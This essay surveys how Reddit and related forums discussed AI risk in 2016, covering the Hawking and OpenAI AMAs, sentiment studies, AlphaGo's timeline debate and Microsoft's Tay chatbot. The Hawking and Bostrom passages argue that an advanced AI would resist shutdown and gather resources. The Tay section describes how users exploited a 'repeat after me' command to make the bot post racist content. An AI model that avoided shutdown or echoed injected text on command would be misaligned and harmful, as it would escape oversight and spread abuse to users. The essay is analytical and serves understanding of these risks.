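# How Reddit discussed AI risk in 2016: AlphaGo, Tay, Concrete Problems in AI Safety and Westworld

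## Which Reddit forums discussed AI risk in 2016, and how can their views be known?

Reddit is an American website made up of user-run discussion forums. In 2016 researchers and lay people argued there about whether artificial intelligence (AI) might become dangerous, and four events that year gave them more to discuss. In March AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Later that month Microsoft withdrew Tay, a chatbot that had started posting racist messages within a day of its release. The research paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out in June, and in October the television channel HBO began showing *Westworld*, a drama about lifelike robots in a theme park.

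It is hard to establish how Reddit users reacted to these events, because Reddit restricts automated access to its threads and the usable evidence is what other people have published about them. A few sites copied out question-and-answer sessions, and social scientists have used software to analyze millions of comments. The published record mostly lacks evidence of what users of a given forum thought in a given month of 2016.

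### How votes and moderators shape what readers see

A subreddit is a forum within Reddit on one subject, and its name begins with "r/". Users post links or text there, other users comment, and anyone with an account can vote a post or comment up or down. Reddit places recent posts with many upvotes at the top of the page. Most readers look only there, so voters decide what most readers see. A high score is therefore good evidence that voters liked a comment, but much weaker evidence that the comment was typical.

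Some subreddits had a far larger audience than others. According to Alfonso's Daily Dot article *Meet Reddit’s newest ‘front page’ community, r/futurology*, in spring 2014 Reddit's administrators kept a list of "default" subreddits that every new account followed automatically. Links posted in them could reach the site's front page, which more than 114 million unique visitors saw in a month.

Volunteer moderators run each subreddit, and readers can't always see their choices. In 2014 two users discovered that r/technology, which had more than five million subscribers and about ten moderators, was using a bot to filter out any post whose headline contained one of 50 terms, including "NSA" and "Bitcoin". One moderator defended the list as the only way to keep out spam. Other users called it censorship, and Reddit's administrators dropped the forum from the default list. A subject may therefore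 be missing from a forum's top posts because members ignored it or because a filter removed it.

AMA ("ask me anything") threads, in which a guest answers users' questions, are better documented than other Reddit threads because journalists often copied the results. Researchers became regular guests after the forum r/science began its own series in January 2014. Its moderators let users display their scientific credentials beside their names. According to LSE's *Why science communicators should mourn the loss of Reddit's Ask Me Anything* (2018), the aim of any AMA was to reach the front page. A successful AMA drew in people who had never visited the host forum, so its questions are a poor guide to the views of regular members.

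### Three forums with different readers

r/MachineLearning was the forum closest to research. A round-up of its most popular posts, TechFeed's *Top /r/MachineLearning Posts, 2016*, recommended it for news, projects and discussion to "veteran machine learning scientists as well as beginners", and listed AlphaGo's victory and an AMA with the Google Brain research team among the year's top stories. Its size is uncertain. The Hive Index's *About r/MachineLearning*, a directory page of no great authority, gives 34,000 members for 2016 and 106,000 for 2017. These look like members gained in each year, because the figures later fall from 1.3 million to 96,000. On that reading the forum gained about 71,000 members from 2013 to the end of 2016, on top of whatever it had before.

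r/Futurology addressed a general audience. It described its subject as future studies and "speculation about the development of humanity, technology, and civilization". When Alfonso wrote about it the forum was two years old, with 163,000 members and 28 moderators, and its moderator said that Reddit had picked it as the 25th default. By 2019 Analytics India Magazine could put it at close to 13.5 million subscribers. Neither figure is for 2016, and the second needs care in any case: if every new account followed the forum automatically, its subscriber count would mostly track registrations on Reddit. It would say little about how many people wanted to read about the future.

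No reliable founding date or 2016 membership figure has been found for r/ControlProblem. The forum is named after a specific question in the debate about advanced AI, so its members had presumably already encountered the argument for long-term risk, but the name does not show whether they accepted it.

### The argument about long-term risk as 2016 began

Long-term risk is the possibility that future AI, far more capable than any existing system, causes a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. The main worry is superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The control problem is how to make sure that a very capable AI does what people want and stays correctable. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought these ideas to a wide readership with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued, roughly, that a system much more intelligent than its makers would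 have reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown whatever its goal was. A slightly wrong goal might then lead to disaster, and the makers might not get a second attempt.

Much depends on how fast such a system would arrive. OpenAI had just launched as a non-profit research company that promised openness when Slate Star Codex's blog essay *Should AI Be Open?* (December 2015) asked when openness would be wise. The essay argues that if AI passes slowly through the human level, there will probably be many systems of about equal ability, people can adjust them until they cooperate, and the main worry is who controls them. Sharing the technology helps with that. Bostrom and others feared a "hard takeoff", in which ability jumps suddenly. For example, an AI as clever as a cow on 1 January might be far more intelligent a month later. People would then have almost no time to adjust it, and sharing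 the technology would not give them more.

Reddit users put questions of this kind to well-known guests in two AMAs just before the events of 2016. The physicist Stephen Hawking's answers appeared in October 2015. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduced six exchanges for the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with extreme risks from technology. Hawking sat on its advisory board. Five exchanges deal with AI surpassing or threatening people, and the other with unemployment. Three of the questioners raised objections.

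One of them taught AI and was used to having "The Terminator Conversation" with students. The teacher thought the media exaggerated the danger. In the teacher's view, software has no motives and ruthlessly optimises a function that people wrote, and the real hazard is the odd case nobody foresaw, as in any complicated program. Hawking largely agreed about the media but wrote: "The real risk with AI isn’t malice but competence." A superintelligent AI would be extremely good at reaching its goals, and people would be in trouble if those goals differed from theirs. Hawking compared people to ants on land that an engineer, who has nothing against ants, is about to flood for a hydroelectric scheme. The two positions are fairly close, since both describe a machine pursuing a badly chosen function, but they assume different levels of capability.

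Another questioner, a recent graduate in AI and cognitive science, found the idea of an existential threat "very foreign" and saw nothing in the field that came close to one. The graduate asked whether Hawking was warning about current techniques or a distant future. Hawking said he meant the latter, and added that researchers had no consensus on when human-level AI would arrive and that nobody who claimed to know should be trusted. He said work on how to make AI beneficial should start at once because it might take decades. His argument doesn't depend on human-level AI arriving soon, and it doesn't dispute the graduate's technical judgement.

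A biologist raised a deeper objection. Living things compete for resources because billions of years of selection favoured those that reproduced, and the biologist asked why an AI, which has no such history, would want to take over anything. Hawking conceded that a designed AI could in principle have any goals. But he cited the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that a very intelligent system would probably develop a drive to survive and acquire more resources, because both help with almost any goal. This answers the biologist's point about evolution, but it assumes a system that plans far ahead in pursuit of a fixed goal. The biologist had no chance to challenge that assumption in the published exchange.

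Another user asked Hawking whether a creature could surpass its creator and where people should draw the line. Hawking replied that Einstein was smarter than his parents. He drew the line at the point where AI becomes better than people at designing AI, because it could then improve itself repeatedly and end up further ahead of humans than humans are of snails. Asked about unemployment, he said that everyone could have a life of leisure if people shared the wealth machines produce, but he thought the trend was away from sharing.

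OpenAI's team followed with an AMA in January 2016. Danger takes up less of the edited selection published by Futurism, a technology news site. Of the dozen questions, one is about ethics and one is directly about safety. In the rest, users asked how the company began, which research it would pursue and whether it would release data.

The user who asked about ethics wanted to know whether OpenAI would have a dedicated committee or leave such judgements to its researchers. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, said there would be a committee, starting with Elon Musk and Sam Altman. He then named the control problem as something that would matter "at some point on the path to very capable AI". His example was a robot whose reward function, the measure of success it is built to pursue, is a large neural network. It might be hard to predict what such a robot would try to do. Nobody could build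 one yet, but Sutskever wanted researchers to see these questions as worth considering even if the problems were decades away. The same month, he said in a podcast interview that full human-level AI might arrive in "some number of decades", according to the partial transcript in *Sutskever on Talking Machines* (Muehlhauser, 2016).

The safety question was well informed. The person who asked it wrote that AI could be very dangerous in "a decade or three", through bad actors or accidents, and that too much openness might turn out to be a mistake. They asked what OpenAI would do if openness and safety conflicted. Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, answered that only the mission of benefiting humanity was fixed and everything else was a tactic. He said OpenAI would put safety first in an irreconcilable conflict, and would be open about any change of approach unless that openness was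 itself unsafe. Slate Star Codex had raised the same difficulty about three weeks earlier, so the argument was clearly circulating among people who followed the subject.

Another user imagined a benevolent genie, one that knew what the wisher meant, offering a computer chip from 2050 or 2100. The user asked whether the team could then, within weeks, produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual tasks that people can do. Andrej Karpathy, one of the researchers, answered in essence, "We're quite far." He said that faster chips would not be enough, because the team also lacked data and algorithms. Even with thousands of robots gathering experience, the team would not know what software to run on them or what objective to give it.

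These exchanges are the closest thing to direct evidence about Reddit users from the months before AlphaGo's match. They show that doubts about "evil AI", arguments over timing and worries about openness all appeared on the site. They cannot show how common each was, because guests choose which questions to answer and editors choose which answers to print.

### What statistical studies can and cannot add

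The largest study, *Emotional talk about robotic technologies on Reddit* (Savela, Garcia and colleagues, 2021), searched an archive of the site for six terms and found 2,821,614 comments mentioning AI, dated from January 2006 to October 2018. The researchers used sentiment analysis software, which scored each comment's wording from −1 to 1. Scores above 0.05 were labelled positive, those below −0.05 negative, and the rest neutral. Of the AI comments, 57% were labelled positive and 34% negative. The negative share was higher than for any of the other terms, which included "robot" (31%) and "bot" (19%).

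The researchers also found that comments with more words about power were less likely to be positive, while those with more words about the future were more likely to be. Savela and colleagues infer that people find AI threatening where it concerns human authority over technology. That inference is relevant to the control problem, but the effect is small. When power words took up ten percentage points more of a comment, the chance of a positive label fell by 7.6 points, and such words made up only about 2.5% of the average comment. The vocabulary is also broad. A comment about which government or company will dominate AI would contain many power words, even if its author had never thought about machines escaping control.

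A more basic problem is that the software's labels often differed from people's judgments. The team asked 539 people to rate a sample of 500 robot and AI comments, and their ratings matched the software's on whether a comment was positive in 61% of cases. Chance alone would have produced about 50% agreement, based on the study's reported statistic for agreement beyond chance (0.224, where 1 would be perfect). These errors may partly cancel out across millions of comments, or they may all lean one way, so the figure of 57% is weak evidence of what Reddit users felt.

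The study also does not show sentiment for 2016. It charts how many comments mentioned AI in each year, and 89% of them date from after 2013, but it does not break sentiment down by year or give separate figures for r/MachineLearning, r/Futurology or r/ControlProblem. The comments for all six terms came from 137,344 subreddits, and the largest contributor was r/AskReddit, a forum for general questions. Savela and colleagues expressly leave the effect of specific events to future research.

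Even if the software had been perfect, its output would not show users' views on long-term risk, because it measures the tone of words rather than what the writer thinks will happen. Hawking's warning that a superintelligent AI would be "extremely good" at achieving its goals contains a strongly positive phrase. A user who called fear of AI stupid would be using a negative word to express confidence. Many people who mention AI also mean the computer-controlled opponents in a video game.

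Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, make the same distinction, noting that ordinary sentiment analysis does not capture optimism or pessimism about the future. They mainly studied the *New York Times* from 1986 to 2016. They paid people to read more than 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots, rate each from pessimistic to optimistic, and mark specific hopes and fears, including the fear of losing control of powerful AI. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period, but the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. Coverage can evidently be favourable overall while fear of catastrophe grows, and a single percentage for "positive" would not show that growth.

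The pair then trained a classifier on the newspaper paragraphs to recognise the fear of losing control of AI, and ran it over every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that contained the words "artificial intelligence". The fear appeared in a rising share of these posts, as it had in the newspaper. In a check on 100 posts the classifier had a precision of 0.8, so about one in five of the posts it flagged did not express the fear. Because it was trained on newspaper prose, it may also miss posts that express the fear in different language. Some of the similarity to the newspaper might come from users reposting the news. This is still the best quantitative evidence on the question because it measures the relevant fear directly, but the data end just before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol.

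Savela, Pellert and colleagues (2025), in *Affective, cognitive, and contextual cues in Reddit posts on artificial intelligence*, examined 455,634 posts from 2005 to 2018 and found that the language was more analytical than emotional. Users also engaged more with the analytical posts. This counts against the idea that panic about AI reliably won attention on Reddit, though a post can argue for extinction risk in analytical language. Yang, Han and Diesner (2025), in *Topics, Temporal Patterns, and Network Characteristics of AI-Related Discourse on Reddit*, studied 26 AI subreddits from 2005 to early 2023 and classified their topics as vanishing, resurgent, ephemeral or emerging. Self-driving cars were a vanishing topic, and "Civilization and AI" was a resurgent one. The main findings of both studies combine many years and forums, so they don't isolate 2016 or the three subreddits.

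Discussion of AI and work was a separate subject, and its tone was mostly positive. Ocal and Crowston (2024), in *Framing and Feelings on Social Media*, analysed 998 post titles and 16,611 comments about intelligent machines and jobs, written between 2013 and 2022. They classed 58% as positive, and their software matched human coders on 91% of the 150 items checked. Of the five emotions they reported in detail, fear was the least common, at 7%, compared with 32% for curiosity. These findings shouldn't be applied to long-term risk, because someone may look forward to robots taking over dull jobs and still worry about what a superintelligence would do.

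*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) reports that posts about chatbots between October 2022 and December 2025 were 38% negative, 20% positive and 42% neutral. The drop from 57% positive in the 2021 study is not evidence that Reddit users came to like AI less or fear it more, because the different samples explain much of the difference. Rahimzadeh and colleagues took 668,063 posts from 20 subreddits about particular companies and their chatbots, where customers go to complain about new versions, and their classifier judged the attitude to the product named in each post. The 2021 study took comments from the whole site and scored their wording. *In GPT we trust* (Fodor and Boncz, 2026), which covers more than ten years of discussion about AI and jobs, found a more positive outlook after ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

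## Did AlphaGo's win change views on how soon powerful AI might come?

AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016 and won four games to one, losing only the fourth. Lee was among the strongest Go players in the world, with 18 world titles according to Google. Every game ended with the loser resigning, according to the Wikipedia article *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*.

People were surprised mostly by how soon AlphaGo won. In January, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) announced that AlphaGo had beaten a professional, the European champion Fan Hui, and called this a feat "previously thought to be at least a decade away". Users of the forecasting site Metaculus had put the chance of a program beating a professional at 30% before the Fan Hui match and 90% afterwards. People changed their minds about Go, but they disagreed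 about whether to change their minds about AGI as well.

### How AlphaGo chose its moves

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory and each other's stones. Dean (2026) explains in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that a computer cannot in practice examine every possible continuation to the end of the game, because a game lasts around 150 moves with around 250 choices at each, which gives roughly 10^360 possibilities. By comparison, the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. AlphaGo therefore had to consider only a few moves at a time and judge positions without playing them out in full.

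DeepMind trained neural networks for these two jobs. A policy network, which proposed moves, first learned to imitate people from about 30 million moves by strong players on an online Go server. It came to predict the human move 57% of the time. The previous record was 44%, according to Silver and Hassabis (2016) in *AlphaGo*. Imitation alone did not make it a strong player. Dean reports that this version won 11% of its games against Pachi, an open-source program.

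The policy network then played more than a million games against earlier versions of itself. After a win, training made the network more likely to play the same way, and after a loss, less likely. The improved network won 85% of its games against Pachi, still without looking ahead. DeepMind had it play another 30 million games against itself and used them to train a value network, which estimated from a single position who would win the game.

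During a match, AlphaGo combined the networks with Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programs had used since the 2000s. The imitation network suggested moves, the search followed the promising ones several steps ahead, and the value network scored the resulting positions. A faster, cruder network also played some of these positions to the end of the game for a second estimate. AlphaGo chose moves only by their chance of winning. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* gives the example of AlphaGo choosing a 90% chance of winning by two stones over an 85% chance of winning by 50.

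None of these parts was new. Dean describes AlphaGo as existing methods combined at very large scale with a lot of careful engineering, and agrees with a DeepMind engineer who called it "a very, very simple program". Both sides of the argument that followed could use this fact. If scaling up familiar methods had worked for Go, it might work for other tasks too. But because the methods were familiar, AlphaGo gave no obvious sign that anyone had discovered how general intelligence works.

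### Five months from Fan Hui to Lee Sedol

AlphaGo beat Fan 5–0 in a private match in London between 5 and 9 October 2015. Fan was not among the world's top 300 players. Lee studied the five published games and predicted that he would beat AlphaGo 5–0, or 4–1 on a bad day. According to Scientific American, he had not accounted for how much more AlphaGo would improve before March by playing against itself.

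The speed of this improvement surprised people who knew the field. On Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers separate from Reddit, the user clickok found it "kinda shocking" that AlphaGo could go from a mid-level professional to world class in months. The blog post *Toughts on alphago beating Lee Sedol* (2016) reproduced the comment on the day of the first game. Clickok drew the general lesson that progress is fairly rapid once someone finds an approach that works.

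The size of the improvement is hard to measure from these two matches. A 5–0 win sets only a lower limit on the winner's strength, and the October program might have beaten much better players than Fan. Lee's confidence is some evidence that the October program would not have beaten him, since he was well qualified to judge its games against Fan. Fan also kept playing AlphaGo during those months and told *Wired* that he had watched it improve. It seems safe to say that the gain was large and took less than half a year.

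### Yudkowsky's case that AI can pass people quickly

Eliezer Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the control problem. He wrote a long Facebook post about the match after the second game, and the Future of Life Institute republished it as *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (Yudkowsky, 2016). In the post, he made three claims about speed.

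Yudkowsky argued that AI capability can jump. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about AGI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and Yudkowsky joked that it had taken only five months to go from landing one person on Mars to overpopulation. He offered AlphaGo as a rough illustration of a later event in which someone gets an exciting result from a more general algorithm, their company pours in researchers and computing power, and five months later something much more important happens.

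Yudkowsky also saw the win as evidence that a single company can leap ahead of everyone else. He had debated this years earlier with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI progress to be spread across many firms trading specialised components. DeepMind had apparently not needed anyone else's components. AlphaGo reused tree search but left out most of the other tricks in existing Go programs, and it beat all of those programs. DeepMind's earlier Atari system had likewise learned dozens of video games with one design.

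Yudkowsky also argued that the range of human ability is narrow, so an improving AI passes through it quickly. DeepMind had fixed the date of the match in advance, so it would have been a coincidence for AlphaGo to be almost exactly as good as Lee on that date. During the first game, he had tweeted that a 3–2 result for either side would surprise him most. He joked that AI had been level with the best human players for "a week in late January", though he had no measurement of AlphaGo's strength at that time.

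The fourth game made Yudkowsky less sure. Professional commentators immediately admired Lee's 78th move. AlphaGo answered it wrongly, then made a series of moves that even beginners could see were bad. The most likely explanation is a known weakness of this kind of search: when every line of play looks lost, the program chooses moves that win only if the opponent blunders. Yudkowsky added a note that the game had "at least partially invalidated" his post. He now thought that AI might stay mostly better than people, but with flaws they could exploit, for longer than he had assumed.

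Chess supports that correction. World champion Garry Kasparov beat IBM's Deep Blue in 1996, with three wins, two draws and a loss, and lost the 1997 rematch by only 3.5 to 2.5. So the best chess computer was roughly level with the best human for at least a year, after its team had worked for more than a decade. Chess and Go are a very small sample, but they suggest that the width of the band depends on the task and on how much effort people put into it.

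### The case that Go is an unusually easy test

People who thought the win showed little about AGI pointed out that Go involves no chance, both players see the whole board, the rules never change and every game has a clear winner. A program can therefore generate as much practice for itself as its owner can pay for. In *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse*, the computer scientist Littman (2016) called the victory a relatively narrow achievement.

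Users of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI where Yudkowsky was influential, had discussed this argument in January, after the Fan Hui result. LessWrong is not part of Reddit, and its members had usually thought about long-term risk far more than most people. Yudkowsky had taken the result as a sign that current algorithms were touching on something fundamental in human intelligence. In the thread *[Link] AlphaGo*, one user objected that people could have made the same inference when computers mastered checkers or chess, and they would have been wrong. Humans can learn from a single example and cope when their surroundings change, and nobody knew how to make neural networks do either without a lot of engineering for each task.

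Another user answered that the brain uses much the same circuitry for vision as for the rest of thinking, so networks that were good at both vision and Go might soon be good at everything. The sceptic replied that a laptop uses the same circuitry for a spreadsheet and a video game. This seems right as far as it goes. Shared hardware shows that one kind of machine can do many things, but it doesn't show how hard it is to find the software for each.

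A more careful version of the optimistic claim was that neural networks could now match people at any well-specified task, given enough training data. One critic objected that some tasks can't supply enough. In modelling the American economy, for example, data from the 1950s may no longer apply, so the amount of useful data can never grow very large. Another objection was that a Go program can wait until a game ends and then credit or blame all of its moves together, whereas someone acting in the world often has to learn from results that are delayed, noisy and hard to trace to a particular decision.

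The same users disagreed about whether AlphaGo learned less efficiently than people do. One estimated that an experienced professional might have seen between 2 and 20 million positions, compared with 29 million in AlphaGo's collection of human games. Another thought 20 million was too high because it implied studying 27 games a day for ten years. The comparison leaves out the tens of millions of games AlphaGo played against itself, so it makes the program's learning look considerably more efficient than it was.

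A narrow system could still be important. In January, the Future of Life Institute (2016) collected experts' reactions to AlphaGo. One expert considered it a more significant advance in machine learning than Deep Blue had been, and thought superhuman Go was probably within reach.

During the match, a LessWrong user drew a lesson nearly opposite to Yudkowsky's. Writing in the thread *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, which opened on 9 March, the user said that AI research now seemed "more incremental and predictable than we thought", and that the danger was therefore probably not a lone programmer in a garage whose AI suddenly improved itself out of control. Someone else asked whether MIRI should rethink its approach, since it had bet against neural networks. A third user described MIRI's bet as increasingly unlikely to pay off but "still not impossible". For these people at least, the match changed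 their views on what powerful AI would be made of and who would build it, as much as when it would come.

### What is known about Reddit's reaction

Some people online were very upset by AlphaGo's win in the first game. They wrote that Go was dead, or that it was no wonder Hawking had warned about AI, though nothing ties these comments to Reddit in particular. One game could not justify a forecast of AGI within a few years. It could not even justify a forecast that AlphaGo would win 5–0, which proved wrong when Lee won a later game.

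There is little direct evidence from Reddit. A blogger wrote in *AlphaGo vs. Lee Sedol* (2016) that they had paid little attention to the match until they saw a chart "on reddit" of how long each move took in game 4, the only game Lee won. A label on the chart marked Lee's "brilliant attack" at move 78. The blogger then read about the whole match and concluded that the result was a coming of age for neural networks. They did not name the subreddit, indicate how many people saw the chart, or give their view of AGI.

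Go players held an AMA after the match. American Go E-Journal's *Latest AlphaGo news coverage* (2016) lists the guests as three professional players, including the commentator Michael Redmond, and three American Go Association officials. None was there as an AI researcher, and the journal did not reproduce the questions.

The round-up of r/MachineLearning's top posts on TechFeed lists the match as "AlphaGO WINS!". The wording is celebratory and the post was evidently popular, but voters could have liked it whether they expected AGI in five years or a hundred. No comparable record of the match has turned up for r/Futurology or r/ControlProblem.

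Elsewhere, at least one AI sceptic did report a change of mind, writing in the blog post *AlphaGo and Our Dystopian AI Future* (2016) that they were now "worried that AI might be for real".

### How the expectations look in 2026

DeepMind's later programs showed that its method was more general than some sceptics had expected. Dean traces how the company removed the parts specific to Go. AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned without any human games, AlphaZero (2018) applied the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi, and MuZero (2020) learned Atari games without being given the rules. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as further support for his view, and in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017) he stressed how simple it was and how fast it had improved. But a simple program that masters one kind of game is weak evidence that AGI would be simple too.

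Outside games the gains were smaller. According to Dean, the MuZero approach improved video compression at YouTube by about 4%, and more specialised versions improved results in areas such as chip layout and sorting routines by 5–30%. In these tasks, as in Go, a computer can score each attempt with little computation. The sceptics were therefore largely right about where AlphaGo's method would work well.

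In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that almost everyone had expected too little. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by that September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

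Todd did not score any forecasts from 2016, and these results do not show that AlphaGo was good evidence for short timelines, since a person can be right about the date for the wrong reason. Todd attributes recent progress to pretraining, reinforcement learning, more computation when a model answers, and software that lets models act as agents. The first three have rough counterparts in AlphaGo, which imitated human moves, improved by trial and error and searched before it played. That resemblance supports the people who saw something general in the method. But AlphaGo was not pretrained on very broad data, and a Go match could not have shown how well such pretraining would work.

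Progress has also only partly fit Yudkowsky's account. Todd says his early forecasts were too slow in large part because, in early 2025, he could not tell whether a faster trend that had begun in 2024 would last, which it did. A steady trend that people underestimate gives more warning than a five-month leap. Yudkowsky has since accepted that AI might remain impressive but not superintelligent for some time. Forecasters were also right about some things, since most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now and Todd finds none.

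### Why faster progress is a separate question from danger

News coverage tended to mix the question of how soon powerful AI might come with the question of how dangerous it would be. Le Roux (2016), in *Rise of the Machines*, reported on the day of the third game that experts thought AI was advancing faster than expected and that people needed to keep it under control. Faster progress leaves less time to solve the control problem, which matters a great deal if the problem is hard, but it isn't evidence that the problem is hard. After the match, someone could have expected AGI 20 years sooner than before and still expected it to be harmless.

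AlphaGo was a poor example of a machine with the wrong goal. DeepMind wanted it to win and trained it to win, which left little room for reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Yudkowsky still drew a warning from the games, arguing that people facing something smarter than themselves may not know they have lost until the end. Professionals had thought the early positions were even, perhaps because AlphaGo was not playing for a visible lead. He added that AlphaGo was probably not hiding its strength, because it had no model of its human opponent. After game 4 he also acknowledged that the positions might have looked even because of a quirk in the search method.

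The World Economic Forum's April 2016 essay *Can artificial intelligence be ethical?* contrasts a game that has "specific rules and a clear goal" with the real world, where an unpredictable environment can expose an error, with disastrous results.

Experts had hesitated to call AlphaGo's bad moves mistakes because its strange moves had so often turned out to be good. At the press conference after game 4, a journalist asked what would happen if a medical system made a recommendation that looked wrong and doctors deferred to it for the same reason. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, answered that AlphaGo was a prototype playing a game and that anything used in healthcare would need stringent testing. Testing would help with errors that people can recognise, but the journalist was asking about errors that experts could not distinguish from very good decisions.

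## What did Tay and Westworld suggest to a general audience about AI going wrong?

People didn't need to be experts to see that Tay was going wrong. Microsoft released the chatbot on 23 March 2016, eight days after AlphaGo's last game against Lee, and withdrew it around midnight after it had praised Hitler. *Westworld*, which premiered in October, showed androids killing people who had abused them. Both made it easy to picture a machine turning against people, though Tay was too simple to do that and the androids' reasons for rebelling have little to do with the usual argument for long-term risk.

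### Tay's day on Twitter

Tay replied to messages on Twitter and two chat apps in the style of an American aged 18 to 24. On its website, as quoted by Snopes, Microsoft said its staff had built Tay mainly from anonymised public data, with some material by improvisational comedians, and promised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Microsoft already ran a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, which about 40 million people used in China. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) says the company wanted to see whether such a chatbot would work in a very different culture.

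A technology blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016), reconstructed what happened next from posts on Twitter and 4chan, an anonymous message board. A thread about Tay started at 11 a.m. on the 4chan forum /pol/, whose users enjoyed provoking people. They goaded Tay more or less at random for nearly six hours, with funny but not very damaging results. At about 4:50 p.m. a Twitter user found that Tay would repeat whatever followed the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later someone posted instructions on 4chan. People could now make Tay post anything they liked and share a screenshot that left out the command.

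*Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) reported that Tay posted Holocaust denial and a sexist insult about the game developer Zoë Quinn. Microsoft deleted many of the posts and took Tay offline after 16 hours. On 25 March it apologised, blaming a "coordinated attack" that exploited a vulnerability it did not describe, and took full responsibility for a "critical oversight". Five days later it switched Tay back on by mistake. According to Know Your Meme's *Tay AI*, the account sent 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes, many of them saying "You are too fast, please take a rest", before Microsoft shut it down again.

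### What Tay learned and what it only repeated

Twitter users certainly made Tay repeat racist remarks. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) searched Tay's more than 96,000 tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had told it to say. It is much less clear that Tay took anything from those exchanges and used it later, although the popular version of the story is that users taught it to be racist.

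The best-known candidate is a reply about the comedian Ricky Gervais. In an otherwise unremarkable conversation, someone asked whether Gervais was an atheist, and Tay answered, without being told what to say, that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". A retrospective in the AI Incident Database gives the reply as an example of Tay absorbing language from trolls. The blog Exploring Possibility Space suggested that Tay had more likely drawn on a large body of text and linked Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism in a stock sentence pattern. The blogger had at first claimed that text entered through "repeat after me" became part of Tay's vocabulary, but withdrew the claim the same day after finding no case of Tay reusing it. But the blogger had no access to Tay's code, and a search of surviving tweets could easily have missed cases of reuse.

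The offensive material may have been in Tay from the beginning. Smerity, in *TayAndYou*, traced one apparently witty reply to a tweet from a month earlier and argued that many of the replies that drew attention were near-copies of old posts. On this account, Microsoft had failed to clean its training data, and Tay might not have learned anything after launch. Neff and Nagy (2016) make this more plausible in *Talking to Bots*, where they describe Tay and XiaoIce as storing past conversations, searching them and ranking the possible answers. Such a program would often reuse other people's old replies, including offensive ones.

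Chatbots of the period could learn abuse from users, though. Exploring Possibility Space quotes a programmer whose bot became racist a day or two after it went live, and who traced the change through the logs to one particularly hostile person. NDTV describes a 2014 game, Bot or Not?, whose bot learned from its conversations. After the game went viral on Reddit, its maker said "Hi!" to the bot and it replied with a racial slur. Tay's copying is well established, and old training data is a good explanation for some of its other output. Tay may also have learned from trolls, but this is poorly documented.

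### Was Tay a prank, an oversight or a warning?

People who dismissed Tay as a prank could point to how little it understood. In TechRepublic's *Why Microsoft's 'Tay' AI bot went wrong* (2016), Louis Rosenberg, the founder of Unanimous AI, compared it to a parrot in a seedy bar. The Verge found that within 15 hours Tay had both called feminism a "cancer" and said it loved feminism, so it is hard to argue that anyone had converted it to an ideology. Users effectively wrote the worst posts themselves by dictating the words to Tay, but that doesn't explain all of the offensive ones. In MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016), a reporter got a crude remark about rape after doing little more than tease Tay about its taste in pop singers.

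Others thought Microsoft should have foreseen the trouble. Quinn wrote that designers have failed if they don't ask how someone could use their product to hurt people. Ingram notes that Gawker had tricked a Coca-Cola bot into posting passages from *Mein Kampf* the year before. Microsoft did take precautions: it filtered Tay's output, ran user studies and stress-tested the bot. It also had some reason for confidence because XiaoIce had behaved well on Chinese social networks. But Neff and Nagy describe those networks as less public than Twitter. XiaoIce's record was therefore weak evidence of how Tay would behave on Twitter, which was already known for harassment.

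Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) make the most general version of this criticism in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*. They define learning software as software that changes its own program in response to its interactions. Developers of ordinary software finish the code before release, so they can usually trace the fault when it fails. Learning software keeps changing after release, so its developers can't be confident about what it will do. They conclude that these developers should expect surprises and are responsible for them. They say Microsoft should at least have had people check Tay's posts before they were public, which would also have left the attackers unsure whether they were succeeding.

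Tay posted more than once a second on average, so that remedy would have required a large staff or a much slower bot. The bigger problem is that the argument depends on Tay having learned. If "repeat after me" was a fixed command that a programmer had left in, as Exploring Possibility Space suggested, then the worst posts came from ordinary software, and ordinary testing should have found the fault. Microsoft would still be to blame, but Tay would be a poor example of the special danger of machines that learn.

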